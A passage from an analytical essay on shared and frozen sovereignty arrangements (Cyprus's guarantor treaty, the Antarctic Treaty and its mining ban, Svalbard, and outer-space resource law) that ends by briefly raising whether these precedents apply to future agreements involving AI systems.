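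His practical objection to separation was strong at the time. Of 619 villages, 393 were wholly or mostly Greek Cypriot, 120 were Turkish Cypriot and 106 were mixed, and they were scattered across the island. A federation of two regions would have forced thousands of people on both sides to move.

### What Article IV allowed

Turkey planned to invade Cyprus in June 1964, but President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey that its NATO allies might not protect it if the Soviet Union responded. In November 1967, after Greek Cypriot forces had attacked two villages, Turkey again threatened to invade. Greece responded by withdrawing several thousand soldiers it had sent to the island in breach of the treaties.

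On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens used the Greek officers of Cyprus's National Guard to overthrow Makarios. They replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a former gunman in the campaign for enosis. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to ask for joint action, but Britain declined. Turkish troops landed on 20 July.

Ecevit relied on Article IV of the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960). The guarantors had to consult each other about any breach. If they could not act together, each "reserves the right to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" what the treaty had created.

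Lawyers disagree about whether "action" includes force. Turkey's defenders argue that any state may protest, so a special right to act must mean something more. They add that Cyprus agreed to the treaty. *International Law and Diplomacy on the Cyprus Question* considers, among the arguments for legality, the principle that a party cannot complain of what it has consented to.

Opponents answer that the treaty does not mention armed force, and that the UN Charter forbids force against a state's territorial integrity and overrides conflicting treaties. Many Greek Cypriots also argue that a country cannot freely consent to a treaty it must accept to gain independence. No international court has ruled on the point.

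Even if Article IV allowed force, its requirement that a guarantor act with the "sole aim" of restoring the 1960 settlement seriously weakens Turkey's case. The military government in Athens and Sampson both fell on 23 July, and Glafcos Clerides, the president of the House, became acting president, as the constitution provided. Turkey nevertheless attacked again on 14 August, after talks in Geneva broke down, and took more than a third of the island. About 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north.

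Turkey could fairly say there was no joint government left to restore, since the Greek Cypriots had run the state alone for ten years. But the treaty also bound the guarantors to prohibit any activity aimed at partition. The July landing is therefore easier to defend than the August offensive, which partitioned the island instead of reversing the coup. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriots declared a state in the north, which only Turkey recognizes. Turkey still cites the treaty to defend its actions, as Cyprus Mail's *Turkey cites Treaty of Guarantee in July 20 message* (2026) reports.

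### Protectors with a side in the quarrel

Lijphart blamed the failure in Cyprus on outsiders imposing power-sharing against the majority's wishes, and on that majority being far larger than the minority. Both points are persuasive, but foreign powers also largely wrote Bosnia's constitution, which has survived. Bosnia has rigid quotas too, so they do not explain the difference either. But Bosnia had a foreign official who could overrule its politicians when they were deadlocked, and in Northern Ireland, London could run the departments when a party walked out. Cyprus had a court that could only strike down laws, and guarantors who were likely to take different sides.

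The effect of such guarantors depends partly on whether people can predict what they will do. Suppose the smaller side, B, has a 0.2 chance of winning a war against A on its own and a 0.6 chance if its protector joins. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

| Both sides expect the protector to | Least A will accept | Least B will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Join in | 0.3 | 0.5 |

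In either case the two demands add up to 0.8, which leaves room for a deal. But if A expects the protector to stay away while B expects it to come, A demands 0.7 and B demands 0.5, which add up to 1.2, so no division can satisfy both. A protector can therefore strengthen B's position without causing a war, as long as its promise is clear.

In Cyprus it was far from clear whether the guarantors would act. The Turkish Cypriots told Plaza that the guarantors had not acted as the community expected during the crisis. By 1974 Turkey had twice threatened to invade without doing so, and the officers in Athens may have concluded that it would hold back again.

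The guarantors did harm, but Turkey's threat in 1967 probably also protected Turkish Cypriots and made enosis less likely. Still, none of the guarantors restored the joint government in 1964, just after it collapsed. Turkey and Greece were defending their own communities, and Britain was also protecting the two military bases it had kept on the island.

Plaza suggested that the United Nations could guarantee a new settlement instead. A neutral guarantor would be less likely to exploit its position but might not act at all, as the League's record in Danzig suggests. *Cyprus shouldn't become Crete* (Adasoy, 2026) argues that Turkey must remain a guarantor for a similar reason. Britain, France, Italy and Russia oversaw Crete's autonomy under the sultan from 1898, yet the island joined Greece in 1913 and its remaining Muslims had to leave ten years later. The comparison explains why Turkish Cypriots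 want a protector with a stake in their safety, but such a protector is also what most worries Greek Cypriots.

### The 2004 vote and the talks since

A plan named after Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, was meant to fix several faults of the 1960 constitution. It proposed a federation of two states with a presidential council, whose chair would rotate every 20 months. Three foreign judges would sit on the supreme court with three from each community, and the court could break deadlocks in the federal government. But the Treaty of Guarantee would stay in force. Turkish troops would leave in stages until only 650 remained, the same number as in 1960.

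On 24 April 2004, 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan and 76 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Many Greek Cypriots objected to Turkey's continuing right to intervene and to the slow withdrawal of its troops. They also had less to lose by voting no, because the European Union had promised Cyprus membership with or without a settlement, and they knew it would join a week later.

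The next major attempt, at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in 2017, ended without agreement amid differences over security and the guarantors' powers, according to *UN Chief Announces New Cyprus Peace Meeting Plans* (IANS, 2026).

Prospects for a settlement improved somewhat when Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, became the Turkish Cypriot leader in October 2025, but the old disputes remain. Cyprus Mail's *Rotating presidency ‘an indispensable component of political equality’* (2026) reports that Erhürman's side insists on a presidency rotating between the communities. In July the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, ruled out any deal that would end Turkey's rights as guarantor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role*.

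Erhürman and the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, agreed on 9 November 2026 to open two more crossing points between north and south, after an earlier agreement to open four had failed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* reports that António Guterres, whose term as UN secretary-general ends this month, will meet both leaders on 10 December.

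## Leaving ownership aside while sharing use: Antarctica and Svalbard

Antarctica has no permanent inhabitants, whereas the constitution of Cyprus had to settle who would govern more than half a million people. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica but have never settled who owns them. A 1920 treaty gave Norway ownership of Svalbard, an archipelago between Norway and the North Pole, but let citizens of every state that joined the treaty use the islands.

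Supporters of such arrangements argue that rivals mostly want title for what it would let them do, or stop others from doing. If they can agree directly on what each may do, nobody has to give up a claim. This should suit the politicians Goddard describes, who can no longer admit that the other side has a case.

A claim freeze can also work when both sides are overconfident about winning a war, which makes it harder to agree on an ordinary division. Suppose A believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war over a stake worth 1, and B believes its own chance is 0.6, though they can't both be right. If each would lose 0.1 by fighting, A will hold out for at least 0.6 and B for at least 0.5, and no division can give them both. Suppose instead that they share the use of the place for a generation, which is worth 0.3 to each, and leave ownership for later. If ownership will then be worth 0.5, A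 values its claim at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and B values its own at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.65 to A and 0.6 to B, so both prefer it to war and don't have to settle their disagreement about who would win.

### Seven claims and the article that froze them

Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claim parts of Antarctica. Russia and the United States have made no claim but say they have grounds for one, as CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* explains. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims all overlap between 53° and 74° west, a sector that includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula. In February 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, near the peninsula's tip. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but Argentina and Chile would not accept the court's authority.

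Twelve states that had worked together on Antarctic research in 1957 and 1958 signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Article IV, reproduced in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), has something for each of them:

| Clause | Rule | Whom it reassures |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Joining does not give up a claim already made | The seven claimants |
| 1(b) | Joining does not give up or weaken any grounds for a claim | Mainly the United States and Russia |
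| 1(c) | Joining does not affect whether a state recognizes anyone else's claim | States that reject all the claims, and the three whose claims overlap |
| 2, first sentence | Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, or create sovereignty | Any state with a rival's station on land it claims |
| 2, second sentence | No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one | Everyone, against latecomers |

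The rule about activities avoids the problem at the Holy Sepulchre, where even sweeping a step can strengthen a claim. In Antarctica, a state can build a station on land that another state claims, and the claimant does not weaken its legal position by allowing it. The United States has a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet.

The claimants have not softened their claims in the treaty's sixty-five years, which fits Hassner's view that time hardens territorial disputes. Argentina's government flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where she gave birth in January 1978, and Chile later arranged a birth at a base of its own. But the claims have done little harm. When Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the fighting stayed north of the treaty area, and their diplomats went on attending the same Antarctic meetings.

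Other articles make it harder to gain a military advantage from being in Antarctica. Article I bans bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article V bans nuclear explosions. Under Article VII, any state with a vote can send observers to any station at any time. There are about 80 stations, and the United States has made more unannounced inspections than any other country, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do*. In January 2026, US inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, among others. But inspectors can only report what they find, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every state involved consents.

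### The mining ban after 2048

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty did not cover minerals. In June 1988 the treaty states adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under controls, but it could not take effect unless every claimant joined. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May 1989 that his country would not sign, and France joined him in proposing a ban instead. The Madrid Protocol of October 1991 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

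Many accounts say that this ban expires in 2048. It has no expiry date. In January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, a second way of changing it becomes available. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (2019) gives the majorities:

| | Available now | Also available from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Agreement among the voting states | Any voting state can demand a review conference |
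| To adopt a change | All 29 voting states | A majority of all parties, including 20 of the 26 that had a vote in 1991 |
| For it to take effect | Ratification by all 29 | Ratification by three-quarters of the voting states, including all 26 |

The need for all 26 is a stricter test than the three-quarters requirement, which 22 of the 29 would meet. Any one of the 26, such as Chile or Australia, could keep the mining ban in force. Either way, a binding set of rules to control mining would have to be in place before the ban could be lifted.

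All the voting states, including Russia and China, adopted a resolution at Helsinki in 2023 that the mining ban does not expire in 2048 "or any other year", according to a US statement in Daily Maverick (2024), a South African newspaper. The same newspaper has called it a "dangerous half-truth" to say that only consensus can lift the ban. It has a point, because the Protocol has an exit clause. If a review conference adopts a change and the change has not taken effect within three years, any state can give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. But a state that wanted to drill would first have to persuade at least 19 of the other original voting states to support mining, and it could not leave before about 2053. Even then, Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would still bind it, so it would have no title to the ground it was drilling.

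The Protocol also lets a tribunal hear disputes about the mining ban, but forbids it to rule on anything covered by Article IV. The drafters evidently thought a ruling on who owned Antarctica would do more damage than mining.

### Twenty-nine governments with a veto

Fifty-eight states have joined the Antarctic Treaty, but only 29 can vote, and a single objection can stop a decision. A state that wants a vote must do substantial research in Antarctica and win the consent of all 29. According to Daily Maverick (2026), Ukraine has blocked the application of Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion, while Russia and China have blocked Canada's. Canada's lack of dedicated Antarctic infrastructure does give its critics an argument. But Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, shows how the two applications became linked, so opposition to one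 made opposition to the other more likely.

Both applications failed again at the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, and so did Türkiye's. *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that China and Russia also opposed listing the emperor penguin as a specially protected species. About 120,000 tourists travelled south in the 2024–25 season, but delegates could not agree on a framework to regulate tourism, as The Strategist, an Australian policy site, complained. Routine work still goes ahead when no powerful state objects. The meeting created two small protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen more, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026).

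Even agreed rules can take decades to come into force. In 2005 the treaty states adopted an annex on who pays for environmental accidents. Japan decided to accept it on 24 November 2026, but eight more states, including the United States and China, must still accept it before it takes effect, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.

A separate commission of 26 countries and the European Union manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, also by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of marine reserves. It has created two, and its October 2026 session was the tenth in a row to add none (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026). China and Russia have blocked most proposals for about 15 years. This year China itself proposed a reserve, in the Cosmonauts Sea (Walters, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, 2026).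 Members agreed to hold an extra meeting before the 2027 session (Eco News, *The Tide Is Turning*, 2026).

Argentina and Chile jointly proposed one of the blocked reserves, off the Antarctic Peninsula. Both claim the neighbouring land, and neither had to concede it to the other to work together. The states that opposed the reserve have no claim there.

Requiring consensus makes existing rules hard to change, which protects the mining ban but also blocks new reserves. Moresnet's old laws survived disagreement in the same way, but Cyprus's tax laws expired. The commission also had a rule that spread the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat, over several areas. It lapsed in 2024 because China and Russia would not renew it, and boats then took the region's largest catch in decades. The overall limit of 620,000 tonnes had no expiry date, so it stayed in force. *The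 krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fleet reached this limit on 12 August 2026 and the fishery closed more than three months early.

### One owner and many users on Svalbard

Before 1920 nobody owned Svalbard, although companies from several countries mined coal there. Norway's draft of the treaty seems to have drawn on a text prepared for a Norwegian coal company, according to Stortinget's *The Svalbard Treaty*, a history from Norway's parliament. Since 1925, in the words of the Norwegian Government's *Framework under international law*, the islands have been an "indivisible and inalienable part" of the kingdom. Title therefore went whole to one state, and the other parties, now more than forty, got rights of use:

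- Article 1 recognizes Norway's full sovereignty.
- Article 2 gives ships and nationals of all parties equal rights to hunt and fish on the islands and in their territorial waters. Norway can restrict this to protect wildlife, but the restrictions must apply equally to its own people.
- Article 3 gives them equal access to the "waters, fjords and ports", and lets them mine and trade on equal terms under Norwegian law.
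- Article 8 says that taxes may pay only for governing Svalbard.
- Article 9 bans naval bases and fortifications and forbids any use of the islands for war.

These limits leave Norway with little to gain from owning Svalbard. The Svalbard Museum explains that income tax is lower there than on the mainland, there is no value added tax, and the Norwegian treasury has to subsidize the administration. Like Andorra's lords, who could not build fortresses in Andorra, Norway cannot easily use its territory against the other parties. Norway can make ordinary decisions without asking anyone, which avoids Antarctica's deadlocks, but the other parties have to rely on it to treat them fairly.

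The treaty's ban on war in Svalbard failed during the Second World War, when both sides sent soldiers and German battleships shelled the settlements in 1943. The following year Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told Norway that the treaty should be scrapped. He wanted the Soviet Union to have Bear Island, the southernmost island, and the rest to become a condominium shared with Norway. Norway rejected this in 1947, and the Soviet Union did not force the matter, even though its army had recently been in northern Norway.

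### Snow crab and the seabed

In 1920 territorial waters reached only a few miles from shore, while Norway's now reach twelve nautical miles. International law has since given coastal states rights over fish out to 200 miles and over the continental shelf, the seabed that extends from their land. Norway argues that it is bound only by the restrictions written in the treaty, and that beyond twelve miles it can favour its own fleet.

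Britain and the European Union, among others, disagree. They argue that Norway has rights in those seas only because the treaty gave it the islands, so the duty of equal treatment should apply there too. On Norway's reading, a Latvian boat has an equal right to fish eleven miles from Svalbard but none at thirteen, where Norway's own authority is weaker. It would have been odd for the negotiators to want this, though they could hardly have had a view about rights that did not yet exist.

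Norway has avoided a confrontation over fish. In 1977 it set up a 200-mile zone around Svalbard and shared out the main quotas largely according to past fishing. This did not work for snow crab, which scientists first recorded in the Barents Sea only in 1996. The EU authorized licences for crab boats, and in January 2017 the Norwegian coast guard seized the *Senator*, a Latvian boat that had one of these licences but no Norwegian permit.

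Norway's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the captain and the owner, SIA North Star, in February 2019. The judges classed the crab as a sedentary species, which belongs to the state that has rights over the seabed. They did not decide whether the Svalbard Treaty covered the shelf, because the boat would have needed Norway's permission either way. North Star then applied for permission, was turned down, and sued. In March 2023 the full court ruled unanimously that the treaty's equal rights stop at the edge of the territorial sea. It held that the treaty's term "territorial waters" had a settled meaning and that later changes in the law of the sea did not broaden it.

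The treaty's wording supports the judges' ruling. But they were Norwegians deciding how much Norway owns, and their ruling does not bind other states. Far more than crab is at stake, because the same rule would apply to oil, gas and minerals under the shelf.

### Containers for Barentsburg and land for sale

Russia still runs a mining town at Barentsburg, on Svalbard. In the summer of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Norway's sanctions stopped Russian lorries at the mainland border from bringing supplies for the town. Russia accused Norway of breaking the Svalbard Treaty. Norway replied that the treaty did not cover a road on the mainland, and within weeks the two countries found a way to get the supplies through without lifting the sanctions. In March 2025 Russia summoned Norway's ambassador and accused Norway of militarizing the islands. Norway maintains that the treaty bans bases and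 warlike use but allows some visits by warships.

The quarrel with China is partly about science. China's 2018 Arctic policy lists research among the activities the treaty entitles China to carry out on Svalbard. Norway says the treaty grants no such right, because Article 5 left research to a later agreement that nobody ever made. China has had a research station there since 2004, with Norway's permission. Norway has also become warier about land. In 2024 it blocked the open sale of Søre Fagerfjord, a privately owned estate priced at €300 million, after reports of Chinese interest.

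None of these disputes has put Norway's title in doubt. Russia and China have good reason to defend the treaty, because it entitles their citizens to be on Svalbard, but they object to Norway's interpretation of it. An owner that decides what the users' rights mean can gradually reduce those rights, as Israel has done in Hebron, although Svalbard's users include states much stronger than Norway.

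### If the resource becomes worth taking

Sceptics say that states respect such treaties only while there is nothing worth taking. Suppose a state thinks an attempt to seize Antarctic minerals would have a 0.6 chance of success. Whether or not it succeeded, the attempt would cost the state 10 in sanctions and lost trade, plus its share in the present arrangement, worth 2. The attempt is worthwhile only if 0.6 times the minerals' value is more than 12, so they must be worth over 20. Their value here is the profit from extracting them, and remote oil under moving ice may yield none. The mining ban has therefore never faced a real test, and its survival so far is weak evidence that states would respect it if mining were profitable.

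Russian geologists have surveyed for oil and gas in Antarctic waters, and Russia and China announced new stations in the unclaimed Marie Byrd Land in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Both activities could be ordinary science, but they could also be preparation for a time when the treaty no longer holds, which Article IV cannot prevent.

But the objection applies to any settlement. Kuwait had clear title to its oil in 1990, and Iraq invaded anyway. Undecided ownership may even discourage seizure, since few companies would spend billions on a platform whose licence most governments refuse to recognize. Some shared resources have also been worth taking all along. Governments agreed on the Svalbard settlement while companies were already mining coal there, and krill boats in Antarctic waters stop fishing when they reach the catch limit.

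The sceptics have a better case at sea, where new wealth has appeared in places the rules did not clearly cover. Around Svalbard, Norway interpreted the gap in its own favour. Something similar happened near South Georgia, which Britain governs and Argentina claims. The island lies north of the Antarctic Treaty area, but the fishing commission sets catch limits there. In 2021 Russia refused to agree to the usual limit for toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish. Britain licensed boats for the next season on its own authority. The United States objected because it thought nobody should fish there without an agreed limit.

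## Who may own or use outer space?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed from the Antarctic model, but it forbids territorial claims altogether instead of freezing them. Governments could do this because nobody had a serious claim to the Moon when they drew up rules for space in the 1960s, whereas seven states already had claims in Antarctica when its treaty was made. The Outer Space Treaty now has 118 parties, including every state that has landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

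Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) allows all states to explore and use space, with access to every area of the Moon and planets. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state keeps ownership of whatever it lands there under Article VIII, so it owns its base but not the ground underneath.

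Neither of the first two articles mentions ice or metal that someone has dug up. If a company can keep what it digs up and exclude others while it digs, a ban on owning the ground may have little effect.

### Giving up what neither side had

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing. That evening, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal. Neither country could yet hold territory on the Moon, and each had reason to fear that the other would get there first.

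Suppose that claiming the Moon would be worth 1 to either side, that losing it to the other would be worth −1, and that a race to claim it would lower each side's payoff by 0.2. If each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2, while a ban on claims is worth 0. A side would prefer the race only if it thought its chance of winning was above 0.6.

The treaty was also an arms-control agreement. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and the US Senate consented to the treaty unanimously in April 1967, according to Defense Daily. The United States and the Soviet Union already had spy satellites passing over each other's territory, and Article I helped protect those satellites. The two countries kept racing to the Moon because landing first would bring prestige, whoever owned the ground.

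Any party can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice under Article XVI, whereas a state that wanted to escape the Antarctic mining ban would have to wait until the 2050s. Inspectors can visit an Antarctic station unannounced, but a state must give reasonable notice before visiting another's Moon base, and the Outer Space Treaty gives no right to inspect satellites in orbit. A state that became confident of reaching something valuable first could withdraw, or look for a reading of the treaty that let it keep what it found.

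### Is mining like fishing?

Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though no state owns the ocean. On this view, mining is one of the uses that Article I allows. The superpowers also brought home lunar rock and soil and treated it as their own, and other states did not object. In 1993 a private buyer at Sotheby's paid $442,500 for a few specks that a Soviet probe had collected.

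Opponents reply that Article II rules out appropriation by use as well as by claim. Article VI allows a company to operate in space only with a state's authorization and supervision. A state that gives a company title to lunar ice is therefore granting something it could not own itself. Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that the treaty does not mention private actors, but Article VI expressly covers "non-governmental entities". He also describes a middle position that would allow mining but require miners to share the proceeds. Its supporters can cite Article I, which requires the use of space to benefit all countries.

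Fishing is an imperfect comparison, because fish breed and move around, while a deposit of ice stays in place and is gone once used. Minerals on the deep seabed are a closer match. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put them under an international authority that licenses mining. But governments needed a separate agreement to do this, which suggests that a general freedom to use the sea had not settled the question of mining.

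The free-use reading is more convincing for material that someone has already removed, since a rock in a laboratory gives its owner no control over the Moon. It is less convincing when extracting the material requires controlling the only deposit within reach.

### The Moon Agreement and its seventeen parties

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) was an attempt to settle the question. It calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning resources "in place". It commits the parties to setting up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. One aim of the regime would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had helped to explore the Moon.

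Sandler describes the agreement as an attempt to clarify that the 1967 ban covers extraction, but the text is less strict. It bars ownership of resources "in place", which leaves room for someone to own ice after removing it, and Article 6 lets scientific missions use lunar minerals to support themselves. The agreement mostly postponed the decision about mining.

Postponement disadvantaged the states most likely to mine. They would have had to develop the technology before knowing what share they could keep, then negotiate that share with money already at stake and many more governments to satisfy. The United States never signed, and campaigners for space settlement lobbied hard against the agreement.

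The agreement had 17 parties in January 2025, according to the United Nations register of treaties. France and India had signed but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 and left a year later. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* points out that Saudi Arabia gave notice less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that endorses mining. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have also signed the Accords but remain in the agreement.

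The Moon Agreement covers only the solar system. The 1967 ban has no outer limit, so it would also apply to the distant galaxies that some writers propose to divide after advanced AI arrives.

### Laws that let companies keep what they dig

In 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens the right to own, transport, use and sell resources they obtain in space. The law disclaims American sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Luxembourg's 2017 law recognizes private ownership of extracted material and requires miners to get a licence. Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws.

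In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, one of which asked for a single dollar. Two of the contracts went to ispace, a Japanese company, and its subsidiary in Luxembourg. The soil had little value to NASA, but a sale on the Moon would set an example of private ownership there.

A practice can become binding international custom if states follow it consistently and believe that the law requires or permits it. Some lawyers argue that the American and Luxembourg laws, together with the NASA contracts, are beginning to create such a custom. Sandler is doubtful, because few states have taken part and others object. At a UN meeting in 2025, governments were still arguing about whether these laws break Article II, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025).

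The Artemis Accords presented the free-use reading to more governments. Eight countries signed them in October 2020. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The clause on resources affirms that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*). The Accords are not legally binding. They apply only to governments' civil activities (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026, *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*).

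China and Russia have not signed the Accords and are pursuing their own framework for cooperation on the Moon, as The Australia Today's *Who Will Own the Moon?* notes. In 2021 they announced plans for an International Lunar Research Station, and they aim to have a basic version near the south pole by about 2035. In 2020 a senior official at Russia's space agency compared American policy on space mining to seizing territory. But the planned station is also meant to test the use of lunar resources, so the two camps may disagree less about mining than about who writes the rules. Some countries have joined both efforts. Serbia, for example, joined the Chinese-led project in 2024 and signed the Accords in July 2026.

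### A safety zone around a patch of ice

Both programmes are interested in the Moon's south pole, where some permanently dark craters hold ice and nearby ridges are sunlit for most of the year. The Accords provide for *safety zones*, areas in which a state announces its operations and asks others to coordinate with it before entering. A zone should be reasonable in size and end when the operation does. Signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas.

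Such zones make sense because the Moon has no air to slow the dust and stones that a lander's exhaust throws up. A careless landing could therefore wreck equipment far away. Article IX of the 1967 treaty already requires states to show "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

Suppose a company finds a round patch of ice 400 metres across, containing 10,000 tonnes of ice, and starts to extract 500 tonnes a year. Its government announces a safety zone with a radius of two kilometres, centred on the patch. The zone covers a hundred times the area of the patch. It also includes a sunlit ridge 1.5 kilometres away, which is the best place nearby for solar panels.

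A second country now wants some of the ice. Nothing in the treaty would forbid it from landing outside the zone and driving a rover to the far side of the patch. But the first company could object that drilling 300 metres from its machines would disturb them. The newcomer would then have to consult, but would not need consent. If it went ahead and something broke, the first country could demand compensation and cite the warning as evidence of fault. Investors and insurers might decide the risk was too great.

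The company would use up the ice in twenty years. The safety zone would then end, as the Accords require, and anyone could visit the crater. The first country would have gained almost everything an owner could get from the place without ever claiming territory.

A narrower zone would help. The government could restrict landings within two kilometres but let rovers through, or agree on a timetable for noisy work. Article 9 of the Moon Agreement goes further by limiting a station to the area it needs and forbidding it to block access to other parts of the Moon. Even then, these rules would not settle how much ice each side could take if both drilled in the same patch.

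### A United Nations text in brackets

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is trying to agree on principles for space resources. In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, set out a timetable, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A consolidated draft was due by early September, followed by up to six meetings from 24 September, and the group aimed to reach consensus by 2027.

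The central dispute remained unresolved in the draft of October 2025. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed principle that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, almost the wording of the Accords. The working group had not reached a common understanding on it, even though a draft preamble from COPUOS, also still in brackets, would make clear that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations.

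The parent committee, which has 110 members and decides everything by consensus, is also in difficulty. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that its June session ended without an agreed report, which left the committee with no agreed agenda for 2027, when the working group is supposed to finish. One obstacle was an American objection to the term "developing countries". Italy, which chairs the committee, was to seek agreement on the agenda at the General Assembly in October.

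### Replace the treaty or explain it

Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty "a weak legal instrument". Nobody can enforce it, and it has no procedure for settling disputes conclusively. They expect the first countries to arrive to take the best sites and leave latecomers with places where they will not get in the way, as in the example of the ice. They would prefer a system that protects space as an environment and licenses activities according to the damage they would do. But they consider the treaty "our best option to date".

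The treaty's record does not settle the argument. No government has annexed any part of the Moon, but none has been able to hold territory there, so the ban on claims has been tested as little as the Antarctic mining ban.

Sandler thinks the treaty mainly needs clearer definitions. He proposes a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the treaty's members like those held under the climate treaties. If the members agreed on what "appropriation" meant, that would guide how everyone interpreted the text, without a formal amendment that each state had to ratify. He also thinks such meetings attract companies, technical experts and public attention, which make compromise easier.

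As Sandler says, the climate meetings have produced many agreed rules. But COPUOS already brings most of the same governments together every year, and the Antarctic Treaty's regular meetings have not overcome vetoes by China and Russia. A new conference could remove the difficulty of ratification, but the United States, China and Russia would still need to want the same definition.

### What the telegraph and the post can teach

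Jacob Haqq-Misra, who studies the settlement of space, has looked for ways to share authority there without dividing territory. His *Sovereignty on Mars* considers the law of the sea and the Antarctic Treaty as models. In *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026), Ferguson and Haqq-Misra turn to two older bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraphs, and the Universal Postal Union, which began in 1874. They use *cooperative sovereignty* to mean that states remain sovereign but treat cooperation as part of sovereignty.

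Ferguson and Haqq-Misra assume that settlers on Mars will be selfish and competitive. Even so, rival settlements would need common radio frequencies, distress signals and connectors for life-support equipment. They call these standards the "Survival Layer" and propose that governments agree on them before anyone leaves Earth. A settlement that used incompatible connectors could not receive help in an emergency, so no one would need to punish it for ignoring the standard. Mining and trade would belong to a looser "Operational Layer", in which settlements could try different rules.

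The unions' history supports part of this. Telegraph officials rejected a plan to put their first headquarters in Paris, under Napoleon III, and chose Switzerland, because rivals might have stayed out of a network that France seemed to control. Cooperation in the postal union came under strain in 2018, when the United States threatened to leave over rates that made it cheap to send parcels from China, and it won a renegotiation. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra conclude that such bodies last only while their members think a breakup would be worse than a compromise. They expect cooperation on Mars to weaken if settlements become self-sufficient.

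The model works best where breaking a rule hurts the rule-breaker. If two settlements broadcast on the same frequency, neither can receive its messages, so both have reason to keep to their channels. But a settlement that takes all the ice benefits at the other's expense. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra acknowledge that the unions are a limited guide to matters such as resource extraction.

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same spot on Earth, but this orbit has room for only a limited number of satellites. The telecommunication union registers positions in it, largely on a first-come, first-served basis, without giving anyone ownership. In 1976, Colombia and several other equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above them. Colombia repeated its claim in March 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States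 on the moon*, and France objected the following January, according to a UK government record.

Developing countries had more success in the International Telecommunication Union, which in 1988 adopted a plan reserving at least one orbital position for every member. A lunar agreement could similarly reserve part of each ice deposit for countries that cannot yet reach it. This would be harder to arrange, because an orbital position can be reused after its satellite has gone, whereas the first miner would have to leave any ice reserved for latecomers in the ground.

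## Do these precedents carry over to AI agents and the long-term future?

Reserving lunar ice for latecomers would require a promise to last for decades. Some researchers who study advanced AI want rules for sharing other stars and galaxies. Those rules might have to last for millions of years, and the researchers expect AI systems to be among the parties to them. Several have looked to past human agreements for guidance.

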